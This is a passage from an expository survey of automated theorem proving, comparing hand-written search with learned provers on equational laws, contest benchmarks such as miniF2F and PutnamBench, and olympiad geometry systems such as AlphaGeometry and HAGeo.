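To refute an implication, a program has to find an operation that obeys one law and breaks the other. For example, define x∘y on the set {0, 1} to be 0 if x and y are both 1, and 1 otherwise. This operation gives the same result in either order. But (0∘0)∘1 is 0 and 0∘(0∘1) is 1, so x∘y = y∘x does not imply the associative law. Operations on small sets, like this one, refute most of the false implications.

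### Vampire on every pair

After the project ended, Janota (2025), in *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*, tested how much of it Vampire could have done alone. He gave it every pair separately, without chaining results together. Vampire alternated between its usual saturation search and a search for finite tables, which uses a SAT solver. The initial limit was 500 on an option that counts millions of processor instructions, which amounts to a fraction of a second. Pairs that were still undecided went on to the next step:

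| Search | Limit per pair | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite tables | 500 | 275,209 | 13,837,151 |
| Saturation | 500 | 7,895,986 | 778 |
| Finite tables | 60 seconds | 0 | 16,302 |
| Saturation | 600 seconds | 2,390 | 36 |
| Finite tables | 600 seconds | 0 | 28 |
| Total | | 8,173,585 | 13,854,295 |

The two short searches settled 99.9% of the pairs. Vampire eventually proved every true implication and left only 1,062 pairs undecided, all of them false. It ran on a 64-core server in its standard modes, so nobody had to design a special method for these laws.

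Saturation refuted 814 implications without producing an operation, by running out of new consequences before it reached a contradiction. No finite table can refute about 820 of the false implications, because they hold for every finite set and fail only for infinite ones. Only 310 of these were among the undecided pairs, so saturation must have settled about 500 of them. The other 752 undecided pairs have finite counterexamples, but Vampire did not find them within ten minutes.

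### The refutations that needed people

*The Equational Theories Project* reports that perhaps two dozen of the false implications needed delicate, individual constructions. One useful technique was to build an infinite multiplication table one entry at a time, under rules that guarantee the next entry can always be filled in without breaking the law. People had to find the right rules for each case. The hardest refutation, which showed that law 1729 does not imply law 817, took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean.

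Provers helped with these constructions too. A participant would propose an extra assumption to simplify the operation, and a prover would test whether the assumption made the unwanted law true. If it did, the participant tried another. The search quickly ruled out many bad assumptions this way.

Experience with the provers also mattered. In a side project on longer laws, the old prover Prover9 took several hours to find a proof that Vampire had missed, but only 0.2 seconds with better settings. Vampire's developers then copied the idea and, after several attempts, found settings that gave a proof in three seconds. Participants also misplaced "for all" in some input files and got false proofs that law 677 implies law 255 on finite sets. In December 2025, that implication and its mirror image were the only ones about finite sets still open.

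### Language models on the same implications

*Less Is More* (2026) studies language models on a benchmark built from the project's results. The models must judge each implication without a prover or any other tool, so they rely on pattern recognition instead of proof search. The paper says this is hard partly because no sound and complete proof procedure exists for the true implications in general. That claim is too strong, because Garrett Birkhoff proved that every true implication has a proof by rewriting. A systematic search will eventually find that proof, although, as with resolution, it may never stop on a false implication.

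Always answering "false" on the full set of these implications would be right 63% of the time. Answering "true" whenever the first law is one of the 1,496 that force a single element, and "false" otherwise, would be right about 95% of the time. A language model would have to do better than this to show that it had learned anything subtle about the laws, and its answers would still come without proofs. Vampire's score of 99.995% counts only pairs on which its search reached a definite result.

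### Making the problems finite

SAT solvers could settle the four combinatorial problems only because mathematicians had reduced each one to a finite problem. This was hardest for Keller's conjecture, which concerns infinitely many cubes in any position. Reducing the seven-dimensional case to a question about 128 lists of digits took mathematicians from 1986 to 2017, and a solver then answered that question in 43 CPU hours.

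Until 2006, nobody knew whether any number of points was enough to guarantee an empty hexagon. Tobias Gerken and Carlos Nicolás independently proved that some number is enough, and the solver later found the smallest such number. The same search would never end for heptagons, because in 1983 Joseph Horton constructed arbitrarily large sets of points with no empty heptagon.

The equational laws differ in allowing infinite sets, but an implication between them still fits on one line and needs no definitions from the rest of mathematics. The Robbins problem had the same form. The subject of Tao's project was chosen partly because it suited computers, so Vampire's success there is weak evidence about mathematics that depends on a large body of earlier theory.

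The search might never have settled the Pythagorean problem, because nobody knew beforehand whether the division would fail at some finite number. If all the whole numbers could be divided, the solver would only have found divisions of larger and larger ranges. Heule and colleagues conjecture that the division eventually fails however many parts are allowed. A solver could at best confirm this for three parts, then four, and so on, each in a separate and probably much longer computation. Proving it for every number of parts would take a general argument.

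## 2021 to 2026: contest problems in proof assistants

Since 2021, researchers have written hundreds of contest problems in the languages of proof assistants and tried both hand-written search and language models on them. The problems are about ordinary numbers and functions, and nobody reduces them to a finite list of cases beforehand, as mathematicians did for Keller's conjecture. Hand-written search has fallen further behind learned systems on these problems than on any of the earlier tests.

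### Two collections of problems

The first widely used collection was miniF2F. Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*, gathered 488 problems from school and undergraduate courses, American contests and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Half of them form the test set. The researchers favoured algebra, number theory and inequalities, because proof assistants had little support for geometry and combinatorics. In one problem, a² + b² = 2, and the task is to show that ab is at most 1. In Lean it looks like this:

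```
theorem product_bound (a b : ℝ) (h : a^2 + b^2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1
```

The first bracket declares that a and b are real numbers, and the second names the assumption h. The claim follows the last colon, and the prover must supply the proof.

PutnamBench is harder than miniF2F. Its problems come from the Putnam Competition, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada whose median score is typically zero. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote 640 of the problems in both Lean and Isabelle, and 412 of them in Rocq (then called Coq). The Lean version now has 672. About 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer, such as all the functions with a certain property, as well as a proof. miniF2F includes the answer in the problem statement, which can remove most of the difficulty. PutnamBench keeps it separate, so a prover can be tested with or without it.

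Both benchmarks give credit for a problem only when the proof assistant accepts a complete proof. Researchers usually report "pass@N", the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Like Moalla and colleagues' system, *MerLean-Prover* (2026) rejects proofs with placeholders or altered statements. It also allows only three standard axioms.

These checks do not catch mistakes in the formal statements. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found that the formal and English versions differ in more than half of miniF2F's problems. When programs had to translate the English into a formal statement before proving it, the best result was 40% on the original collection and 70% on a corrected one. Most published scores come from tests without the translation step, so they can be compared with each other, but some of the formal problems are easier or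 harder than the originals.

### From a handful to all of them

In 2021 the two approaches were still close. Zheng and colleagues wrote a search that tries 17 proof commands in a fixed order of priority, and it solved 44 of the 244 test problems in Lean (18.0%). GPT-f, a language model with 700 million trained weights, solved 24.6% in one attempt. Each program could explore up to 128 positions and try 16 or 17 commands at each, so GPT-f's lead of about seven points came from better commands, though it needed far more computation to choose them.

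The later figures in this table come from *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026):

| Prover on miniF2F in Lean | Attempts per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's built-in search command, tidy (2021) | 1 | 5.3% |
| Scripted search with 17 commands (2021) | 1 | 18.0% |
| GPT-f (2021) | 1 | 24.6% |
| GPT-f (2021) | 8 | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671 billion weights (2025) | 32 | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671 billion weights (2025) | 8,192 | 88.9% |
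| Pythagoras-Prover, 4 billion weights (2026) | 32 | 86.1% |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 4 billion weights (2026) | 2,048 | 89.8% |

Almost every initial score on PutnamBench was at or near zero. Tsoukalas and colleagues solved only six different problems across all their experiments. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the Lean leaderboard as of January 2026. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports the final result, from August.

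| Prover on PutnamBench | Solved | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|
| CoqHammer, a hammer for Rocq (2024) | 0 of 412 | 120 seconds |
| Sledgehammer (2024) | 3 of 640 | 120 seconds |
| GPT-4 in Lean (2024) | 1 of 640 | 10 attempts |
| GPT-4 with Sledgehammer (2024) | 4 of 640 | 10 attempts |
| Self-play Theorem Prover (2025) | 8 of 672 | 3,200 attempts |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) | 47 of 672 | 1,024 attempts |
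| Goedel-Prover-V2 (2025) | 86 of 672 | 184 attempts |
| Seed-Prover (2025) | 329 of 672 | its "medium" setting |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 (2025) | 581 of 672 | 10 days on an H20 graphics processor |
| Aleph (January 2026) | 668 of 672 | $68 on average, limit $1,400 |
| Aleph (August 2026) | 672 of 672 | $74 on average, highest $1,469 |

In 2024, Sledgehammer outperformed GPT-4, and using both gave the best result. Within two years, learned provers had solved all the problems.

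Aleph had a far larger budget than Sledgehammer. At two minutes per problem, Sledgehammer could have used at most about 21 hours on the whole benchmark. Aleph averaged just over six hours per problem and took almost three days on the slowest, and its complete run cost just under $50,000. Most problems no longer need that much, since the plain loop built by Moalla and colleagues solved 598 of the 672 for about a dollar each.

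Extra time would probably not have closed the gap for hand-written search. Zheng and colleagues' scripted search solved 23 problems when allowed to explore one position, 44 with eight positions, and still 44 with 128. By contrast, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that each doubling of computation adds roughly the same number of solved PutnamBench problems. Aleph's results in January also rose with its spending limit, from 500 problems at $100 to 637 at $400 and 668 at $1,400.

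Sutton's argument predicts this pattern, in which the learned systems' lead grows with computation. The comparison is unfair to specified search in one respect, because a script with 17 commands soon runs out of things to try. Vampire has hundreds of strategies and might level off much later.

### Expressions that the problem does not contain

The problem about ab shows what stopped the scripted search. Lean's linarith command proves inequalities by adding up multiples of known ones. It treats a², b² and ab as three unrelated quantities, say u, v and w. The assumption is then u + v = 2, and denying the claim gives w > 1. Both hold when u = 1, v = 1 and w = 5, so they do not contradict each other.

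One more fact, that the square of a − b cannot be negative, is enough for linarith to find a contradiction. Expanding the square gives a² − 2ab + b² ≥ 0, or u − 2w + v ≥ 0. Since u + v = 2, this means 2 − 2w ≥ 0, so w is at most 1. GPT-f solved the problem by calling nlinarith, a version of linarith that also multiplies inequalities together, and giving it as hints the facts that the squares of a, b and a − b are not negative. Zheng and colleagues report that nlinarith cannot prove the claim without hints.

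A hammer can easily find the fact that no square is negative, but choosing which square to use is hard. The expression a − b does not appear in the problem, and neither do a + b, a − 2b or endless other candidates. Unification only matches expressions that a prover already has. Provers can build new ones by combining axioms, as ENIGMA did when it produced n! + 1 in its proof about primes, but combining the axioms of arithmetic also produces huge numbers of useless expressions.

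Many contest problems require finding an object with a given property, called a witness. Problem B1 from the 1988 Putnam is to show that for any whole numbers a and b that are at least 2, there are positive whole numbers x, y and z such that ab = xy + xz + yz + 1. Choosing a − 1, b − 1 and 1 works, and the rest is routine algebra. GPT-4 made this choice in Lean on its first attempt. COPRA, a program that prompts GPT-4 for one step at a time, first tried 1, 1 and ab − 1 in Rocq. Those values make the right-hand side 2ab, so it had to choose again. CoqHammer did not solve the problem, and neither Sledgehammer nor GPT-4 solved it in Isabelle.

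Induction often requires inventing a new claim. Suppose we want to show that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² is always less than 2. Knowing this for one value of n doesn't help with the next, because the extra term might take the sum past 2. The stronger claim that the sum is at most 2 − 1/n is easier to prove. When n increases by one, this bound rises by 1/n − 1/(n+1), which is more than the new term, 1/(n+1)². Most automated provers never search for a stronger claim like this.

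*AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) attributes the limits of early symbolic methods to the number of possible paths, which grows exponentially with proof length. Contest problems can be difficult even when the proof is short, because a single step may require choosing among infinitely many expressions.

The three problems that Sledgehammer solved need no such invention. Like the laws in the Equational Theories Project, all three concern a set with one operation, and no other problem in the benchmark does. In one, the operation obeys (a∘b)∘a = b, and the task is to prove a∘(b∘a) = b. Swapping the letters in the law gives (b∘a)∘b = a. Replacing the first a in a∘(b∘a) with (b∘a)∘b gives ((b∘a)∘b)∘(b∘a). This is the left side of the law with b∘a in place of a, so it equals b. A prover can find every expression in this proof by matching parts of the law against each other.

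### Lean's own automation

Several of Lean's proof commands, called tactics, do substantial work without a trained model. The ring tactic proves algebraic identities, and norm_num does calculations with particular numbers. Both ring and linarith are decision procedures, which means they settle every question of a certain type. The simp tactic simplifies a goal using library theorems that people have labelled for this purpose. Aesop searches through a list of rules that users can extend. A newer tactic, grind, borrows methods from SMT solvers, which add reasoning about equality and arithmetic to a SAT solver.

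Arithmetic tactics accounted for much of the scripted search's success on miniF2F. Zheng and colleagues put four of them at the top of its list of tactics, and the proofs it found averaged less than two steps. The general-purpose Tidy solved 13 problems.

Automation that can use a large library is easy to overestimate, because the library may already contain the answer. *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (2025) describes a test of three search tools, including Aesop, on 74 elementary facts about whole numbers. Aesop can call simp, so it could have "proved" a theorem by looking it up. To prevent this, the researchers removed the simp label from the relevant library theorems and restored each label only after the point where the test asks for that theorem's proof.

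Learned provers depend on these tactics too. Zheng and colleagues also tested GPT-f in Metamath, a proof language with a single rule of substitution, where even adding two numbers can take many steps. With the same computation at test time, GPT-f solved 1.3% of the problems in Metamath and 24.6% in Lean. The training data differed, but the researchers attributed the gap mainly to Lean's tactics, which let the model learn to guide existing automation instead of doing every step itself.

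GPT-4's proof of the 1988 Putnam problem divides the work in the same way. The model chose x, y and z, and the tactics linarith and ring did the rest. In Draft, Sketch, and Prove, which combines GPT-4 with Sledgehammer, the model wrote an outline and Sledgehammer filled in the gaps. Sledgehammer alone could not solve two of the four problems that the combination solved. The learned provers' scores therefore depend partly on specified search, which completes the routine steps once a model has supplied the right expression.

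### How a language-model prover learns

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, learned from proofs that Lean had checked. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), its training worked like this:

1. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean.
2. Another model searched for a proof or a disproof of each statement, one step at a time.
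3. Lean checked the results.
4. Training on the successful proofs made the model more likely to choose similar steps, and it then tried harder problems.

AlphaProof's search and training method came from AlphaZero, an earlier program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. ENIGMA got better at proving theorems from the Mizar library through a similar cycle, but it learned only to rank clauses that the prover E had already derived. AlphaProof's model proposes the proof steps, so it can introduce a new expression such as a − b.

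A translated problem may be false, so it helps to look for disproofs as well as proofs. A disproof of a mistranslated problem is still correct mathematics, and the model can learn from it. Lean's checker keeps plausible but wrong arguments out of the training data, which is much harder to do with proofs in ordinary language.

AlphaProof also trained during the contest. It generated variations of each problem, learned from those it could prove, and continued until it found a full solution. For the problem about ab, a variation might be to prove that ab is at most 4 when a² + b² = 8. Anyone predicting the search would have had to predict changes in the model as well as its choices.

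More recent systems break a proof into many lemmas, which are smaller theorems that lead to the final one. In the problem about the sum of fractions, the claim that the sum is at most 2 − 1/n would be a lemma. Lean can check each lemma separately, so a system can keep the ones it has proved and work on the rest. Aleph's solutions to PutnamBench contain 18 theorems or lemmas and 924 lines of Lean on average, and the longest has 7,598 lines. Aleph ran Lean to check its work about 2,500 times per problem, and more than 37,000 times on one problem.

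Aleph also had the English version of each problem and found 28 formal statements that did not match the English. People checked its corrections, and the PutnamBench maintainers accepted all of them.

### The olympiad from 2024 to 2026

The IMO sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. For each, it had to find the answer as well as prove it. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, which brought the combined score to 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

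At the 2025 IMO, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 points with general language models that worked in ordinary language. The IMO certified Google's result, while OpenAI tested its model on the same problems without officially entering, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Formal provers remained competitive. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved five of the six problems with proofs in Lean, using up to 20 days of H20 processor time per problem.

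AI systems earned their first perfect scores in July 2026. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, earned all 42 points. Huawei announced the same score for its system Celia. Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved it, according to *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), from the news site InternetUA. RedNote said the organizers released the problems to AI companies after the students had finished, then graded the companies' solutions. An investor tried the problems on four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each.

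When a system writes a proof in ordinary language, neither the search nor the checking is transparent, so the proof is only as reliable as the people who read it. People can check six problems a year this way, but it would be hard to check thousands of proofs, or a single proof thousands of lines long.

### Renamed symbols and new problems

Solutions to old contest problems are easy to find in books and online, so a language model may have seen them during training. In 2024, Tsoukalas and colleagues found no existing formal proofs of their problems, but acknowledged that a model could still benefit from having read the informal proofs. High scores might therefore reflect memory more than an ability to reason about new problems.

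Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested this by removing the familiar names from the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial in which beginners prove basic facts about whole numbers, such as that the order of addition doesn't matter. In his version, the Obfuscated Natural Number Game, random characters gradually replace the names of every definition, operation, axiom and theorem, but the logic stays the same. Models had to use basic steps such as rewriting and induction, without the library or powerful tactics like simp and linarith.

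Li gave five models 68 problems at six levels of scrambling, asking each model five times per problem at each level:

| Model | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | fell significantly | rose significantly |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | fell significantly | rose significantly |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no significant change | rose significantly |
| GPT-5 | no significant change | rose significantly |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | no significant change | rose significantly |

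Renaming would not affect a prover that selects the lightest clause. If random strings replaced "logician" and "patient" in the problem about Ada, each clause would have the same weight and the prover would take the same four turns. If a language model slows down or makes more mistakes after the renaming, it must have been using the names.

In Li's results, whether a model reasons at length before answering seems to matter more than how new it is. The three models that showed no significant loss of accuracy after renaming all reason this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost accuracy and DeepSeek-R1 did not, even though Sonnet 4.5 came out months later. Li overstates the result by saying that the three models' accuracy stayed the same. The result for GPT-5 was close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.086, against 0.05), so a small loss is quite possible. The test also keeps the structure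 of ordinary arithmetic, which a model might recognize under any names, although Li saw no model mention it.

Solving new contest problems is stronger evidence against memorization. The Putnam of December 2025 had 12 problems, and Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports eight solutions in Lean by the end of the competition and the other four within days. One of the proofs has 1,333 lines and 78 theorems. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reports that another system solved all 12, with a budget of about $50 for most problems, $300 for one and $1,000 for the hardest. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11, and Aristotle solved 10. MerLean-Prover also solved all 12, but months later, when solutions were already public. AxiomProver's first eight solutions are the most convincing evidence because it found them before the contest ended.

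With PutnamBench complete, researchers have moved on to harder collections. The Lean project runs lean-eval, a public benchmark of difficult theorems, most of which have known proofs in ordinary language. AxiomProver leads it with 264 solved. On FormalQualBench, another collection, MerLean-Prover solved 10 of 23 problems, nine of them within four hours each.

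## 2024 and 2025: olympiad geometry with and without neural networks

According to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, AlphaGeometry 2 was used instead of AlphaProof on the geometry problem at the 2024 IMO because Lean's library lacked basic notions such as the circle inscribed in a triangle. Geometry provers use their own small languages, and they offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison between specified search and learned guidance. Both kinds of prover draw conclusions from a figure with much the same kind of engine. They differ mainly in how they choose extra points to add to the figure, since some follow written rules and others use a neural network.

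### Coordinates and rules

Herbert Gelernter presented the first geometry prover in 1959. It used a diagram to guide its search for a proof.

In 1978 Wu Wen-tsün published a method that replaces the figure with equations between coordinates. For example, to show that a triangle drawn in a semicircle has a right angle, we put the centre of the circle at the origin, the ends of the diameter at (−r, 0) and (r, 0), and the third corner at (x, y). The third corner lies on the circle, so x² + y² − r² = 0. The angle there is a right angle if (x + r)(x − r) + y² = 0. The left side expands to x² + y² − r², which we already know is zero.

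In harder problems, Wu's method divides the conclusion by the assumptions, one variable at a time. If the remainder is zero, the theorem holds except in cases the method lists, such as triangles whose corners lie on one line. The method can in principle settle any geometric statement that equations can express, but the polynomials may fill the computer's memory, and a person can't read them as a geometric argument.

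In 2000, Shang-Ching Chou, Xiao-Shan Gao and Jing-Zhong Zhang described a more readable approach, the deductive database. It stores facts about the figure, such as "A, B and C are on one line", and applies if-then rules from geometry until no rule gives a new fact.

### An angle chase as linear equations

Many olympiad proofs also need long angle calculations, which a fixed list of rules handles badly. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) built AlphaGeometry's engine by combining a deductive database with linear algebra.

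Here is a small problem of the kind it can solve. Two circles cross at P and Q. A line through P meets the first circle again at A and the second at B. A line through Q meets the first circle again at C and the second at D. The goal is to prove that AC and BD are parallel.

The engine gives each line a direction, which is its angle to the horizontal, ignoring multiples of 180°. Let p be the direction of the line through A, P and B, and q the direction of the line through C, Q and D. Let m, x and y be the directions of PQ, AC and BD. The database contains a rule that two points on a circle see any chord of it at the same angle. Applying the rule to each circle gives an equation:

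| Fact | Angles that must be equal | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, P and Q are on a circle | from AC to AP, and from QC to QP | p − x = m − q |
| B, D, P and Q are on a circle | from BD to BP, and from QD to QP | p − y = m − q |

Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = y, so AC and BD are parallel.

The engine does this with Gaussian elimination, a standard way to solve linear equations by removing one unknown at a time. It handles ratios the same way after taking logarithms, which turn AB/CD = EF/GH into log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. Any new fact, such as the parallel lines here, goes back to the database, where it may trigger another rule. The two parts take turns until neither produces a new fact, usually within seconds or a few minutes.

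Both the rules and the algebra are necessary. *Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, August 2026) tested a similar engine on 231 textbook and contest problems. The engine solved 207 with both parts, 74 without the algebra and 2 without the rules.

This procedure resembles saturation, except that a figure has a fixed number of points, so the engine can derive everything its rules allow and then stop. It needs no guidance, because it never has to choose a clause or step.

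### Points that the problem does not mention

The engine often stops before it reaches the goal. Suppose it has no rule about isosceles triangles and must prove that the angles at B and C are equal if AB = AC. It can deduce little from the three corners alone. If someone adds D, the midpoint of BC, the triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal.

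D is an auxiliary point. Like the expression a − b in the proof of the inequality about ab, it does not appear in the problem, and the rest of the proof is routine once somebody supplies it.

There are too many possible points to try them all. Ten points in general position have 45 midpoints. Reflecting one point in another gives 90 more candidates, the feet of perpendiculars from points to lines give 360, and the intersections of lines give 630. That makes 1,125 candidates, not counting any constructed with circles, and more than two quintillion ways to choose six in a row.

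### AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry chooses its points with a language model of 151 million trained weights. No large collection of formal geometry proofs existed to train it on, so Trinh and colleagues made one. They generated nearly a billion random figures and ran the engine on each. For every conclusion, a program traced which facts the proof had used. Sometimes the proof depended on a point that the statement didn't need, like D in the isosceles triangle. The program then moved that point from the problem to the solution, which gave the model an example of a useful addition. Of the 100 million theorems they collected, 9 million had such points.

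To solve a problem, AlphaGeometry first runs the engine. If that fails, the model proposes points, the engine tries each one, and the search continues from the most promising proposals.

The test set, IMO-30, contains 30 geometry problems from the IMOs of 2000 to 2022. Trinh and colleagues tried several sources of extra points with the same engine:

| Source of extra points | Solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
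| None | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 15 |
| Hand-written templates | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's trained model | 25 |

An average gold medallist would solve 25.9 of these problems and an average contestant 15.2, judging by their contest scores. The templates ran on 250 processes for an hour and a half, which is a fair amount of computation. With the 2024 engine, a trained model clearly beat written rules. The lead was smaller on the 231 easier problems, where AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the templates 92.2%.

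### Wu's method, re-examined

Trinh and colleagues also reported that Wu's method solved ten of the 30 problems, with up to 48 hours for each. Three months later Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, translated the problems again by hand and solved 15. They used a laptop and a five-minute limit, so extra computing time can't explain the improvement. Fourteen of the 15 took less than five seconds. They could not enter four other problems into the software, so the method solved 15 of the 26 it attempted.

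Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine, run together without the language model, solved 21 problems on the laptop. Wu's method also solved two problems that the full AlphaGeometry system had not, bringing their combined total to 27. Sinha and colleagues thought that purely traditional methods might eventually overtake AlphaGeometry.

### Learned systems reach 30

Learned systems improved first. In *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) presented TongGeometry, which solved all 30 problems. It uses one language model to suggest points and another to estimate how many steps remain. The system needed at most 38 minutes per problem on a machine with 32 processor cores and one graphics card.

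*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaGeometry2 also solved all 30 problems. It uses larger language models, trained on about 300 million theorems, and runs several searches that share the facts they prove. A single search solved 28. On a wider set of 50 problems covering all IMO geometry from 2000 to 2024, AlphaGeometry2 solved 42, while an average gold medallist would solve 40.9.

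The new engine is faster too, taking 3.4 seconds on 25 IMO problems where the old one took 1,180. It can also handle two names for the same point. Suppose we have to show that lines a and b cross on a certain circle. It may be easier to start from a point where a meets the circle and prove that it lies on b. That point must then be where a and b cross, because two different lines cross only once. The old engine could not finish this argument because it assumed that points with different names were different.

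Chervonyi and colleagues say that their geometry experts saw "superhuman creativity" in some of AlphaGeometry2's solutions. Their first example is the 2024 IMO problem, about a triangle ABC whose angle bisectors meet at I. AlphaGeometry2 solved it by adding a single point E on the line BI, with AEB a right angle.

### Choosing points by coincidence

HAGeo, a prover with no neural network, chooses points by looking for coincidences in an accurate drawing. Three lines rarely pass through one point by chance. If they do, there is probably a theorem behind it, and the proof may need that theorem. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, turned this idea into six rules. The examples in the table are for a triangle ABC:

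| HAGeo may add | Example |
|---|---|
| a point where three or more lines meet | the lines from each corner to the point where the inscribed circle touches the opposite side |
| a point where lines and circles, at least three in all, meet | the bisector of the angle at A, the perpendicular bisector of BC, and the circle through A, B and C |
| the midpoint of two points, if it lies on another line or circle | the midpoint between A and H, the point where the altitudes meet, which is on the circle through the midpoints of the sides |
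| the reflection of one point in another, if it lies on another line or circle | the reflection of H in the midpoint of BC, which is on the circle through A, B and C |
| the foot of a perpendicular from a point to a line, if it lies on a second line | the foot of the perpendicular from B to the bisector at A, which is on the line joining the midpoints of AB and BC |
| a random construction | the third corner of an equilateral triangle on two existing points |

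HAGeo can also construct an existing point again in a different way, to allow arguments like the one about lines a and b.

The program works out the coincidences from coordinates, but the engine still has to prove every step. HAGeo first runs the engine on the original figure. If this fails, it adds points in six rounds, each time listing the candidates under the rules and picking one at random. It then runs the engine again, and if there is still no proof, it starts over with a new set of points.

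AlphaGeometry2's point E fits the fifth rule. It is the foot of the perpendicular from A to BI and also lies on the line through the midpoints of AB and AC, two points already in the problem. HAGeo solved the same problem in less than 20 seconds.

All of HAGeo's rules are set by hand, and a person can read why any point was a candidate. HAGeo picks among the candidates at random, so nobody can predict its choices, but the same random numbers would reproduce the run. It is therefore specified search, though its choices are less predictable than those of a prover that always takes the lightest clause.

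On IMO-30, HAGeo's engine solved 15 problems by itself and 25 with randomly chosen points, as many as AlphaGeometry. With the six rules and up to 4,096 attempts, it solved 28, the same as a single AlphaGeometry2 search. The July 2026 conference version by Duan and colleagues reports the same score.

### The 409 problems

The thirty problems in IMO-30 are too few to rank provers whose scores differ by two or three problems, and most are fairly easy for olympiad problems. Duan and colleagues therefore assembled HAGeo-409, a set of 409 problems that users of a Chinese olympiad training app had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. The average rating is 3.47, compared with 2.85 for IMO-30.

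| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 149 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 93 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 36 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 287 |

All the provers ran on a machine with 64 processor cores, and each run of the engine lasted at most 60 seconds. AlphaGeometry also had a graphics processor. Its model had an hour and a half to propose points, and its engine had another hour and a half to try them.

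HAGeo improved most over AlphaGeometry on problems of medium difficulty (levels 4 to 5), where it solved more than twice as many. It solved only nine of the 65 hardest problems, even with 8,192 attempts.

### Engine or guidance?

HAGeo solved 86 more problems than AlphaGeometry, but the two systems differ in their engines as well as their guidance. Duan and colleagues measured an average of 42.77 seconds per IMO-30 problem for AlphaGeometry's engine and 1.75 seconds for their own.

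The random baseline helps separate the effect of guidance from that of the engine and test conditions. With random points, HAGeo's engine solved 27 more problems than AlphaGeometry. A model trained on millions of useful points should choose better than chance, so the better engine and the test conditions probably account for at least that much of HAGeo's lead. The remaining 59 problems of the lead are better evidence about guidance, because the random points and HAGeo's rules were tested with the same engine and number of attempts. Even with 8,192 attempts, the engine solved only 218 problems using random points, so the rules helped more than a fourfold increase in attempts.

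The slow engine also limited how far AlphaGeometry could search. In 90 minutes, 64 cores can complete about 8,100 runs of 42.77 seconds. Duan and colleagues therefore reduced AlphaGeometry's maximum number of proposals from the original 262,144 to 8,192. Trinh and colleagues had found that a much narrower search lowered AlphaGeometry's score on IMO-30 from 25 to 21. The 60-second limit probably also cut off some of the engine's runs, since it isn't far above their average time.

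HAGeo made 2,048 attempts, no more than AlphaGeometry's search allowed, so it did not win by making more attempts. Its engine also had the advantage of being able to handle two names for the same point. This matters mostly after a program has added points, so it would make little difference when the engines run alone, where they solved 15 and 14 problems.

Duan and colleagues did not run AlphaGeometry's proposals on their own engine, an experiment that would separate the engine's contribution from that of the guidance. The experiment looks feasible. At 1.75 seconds per run, 64 cores could try all 262,144 proposals for a problem in about two hours, or somewhat longer if the added points slow the engine down.

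The closest substitute comes from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GenesisGeo*. They built an engine about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and tested it both with rules like HAGeo's and with a language model of their own. They also tried the rules on two other engines, the one published for AlphaGeometry2 and an open-source engine called Newclid. These are the results on HAGeo-409, without five problems that AlphaGeometry's language cannot express:

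| Engine | No extra points | HAGeo-style rules, 8,192 attempts | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry2's | 87 | 231 | – |
| Newclid | 104 | 249 | – |
| GenesisGeo's | 103 | 270 | 270 reading text, 278 also seeing the diagram |

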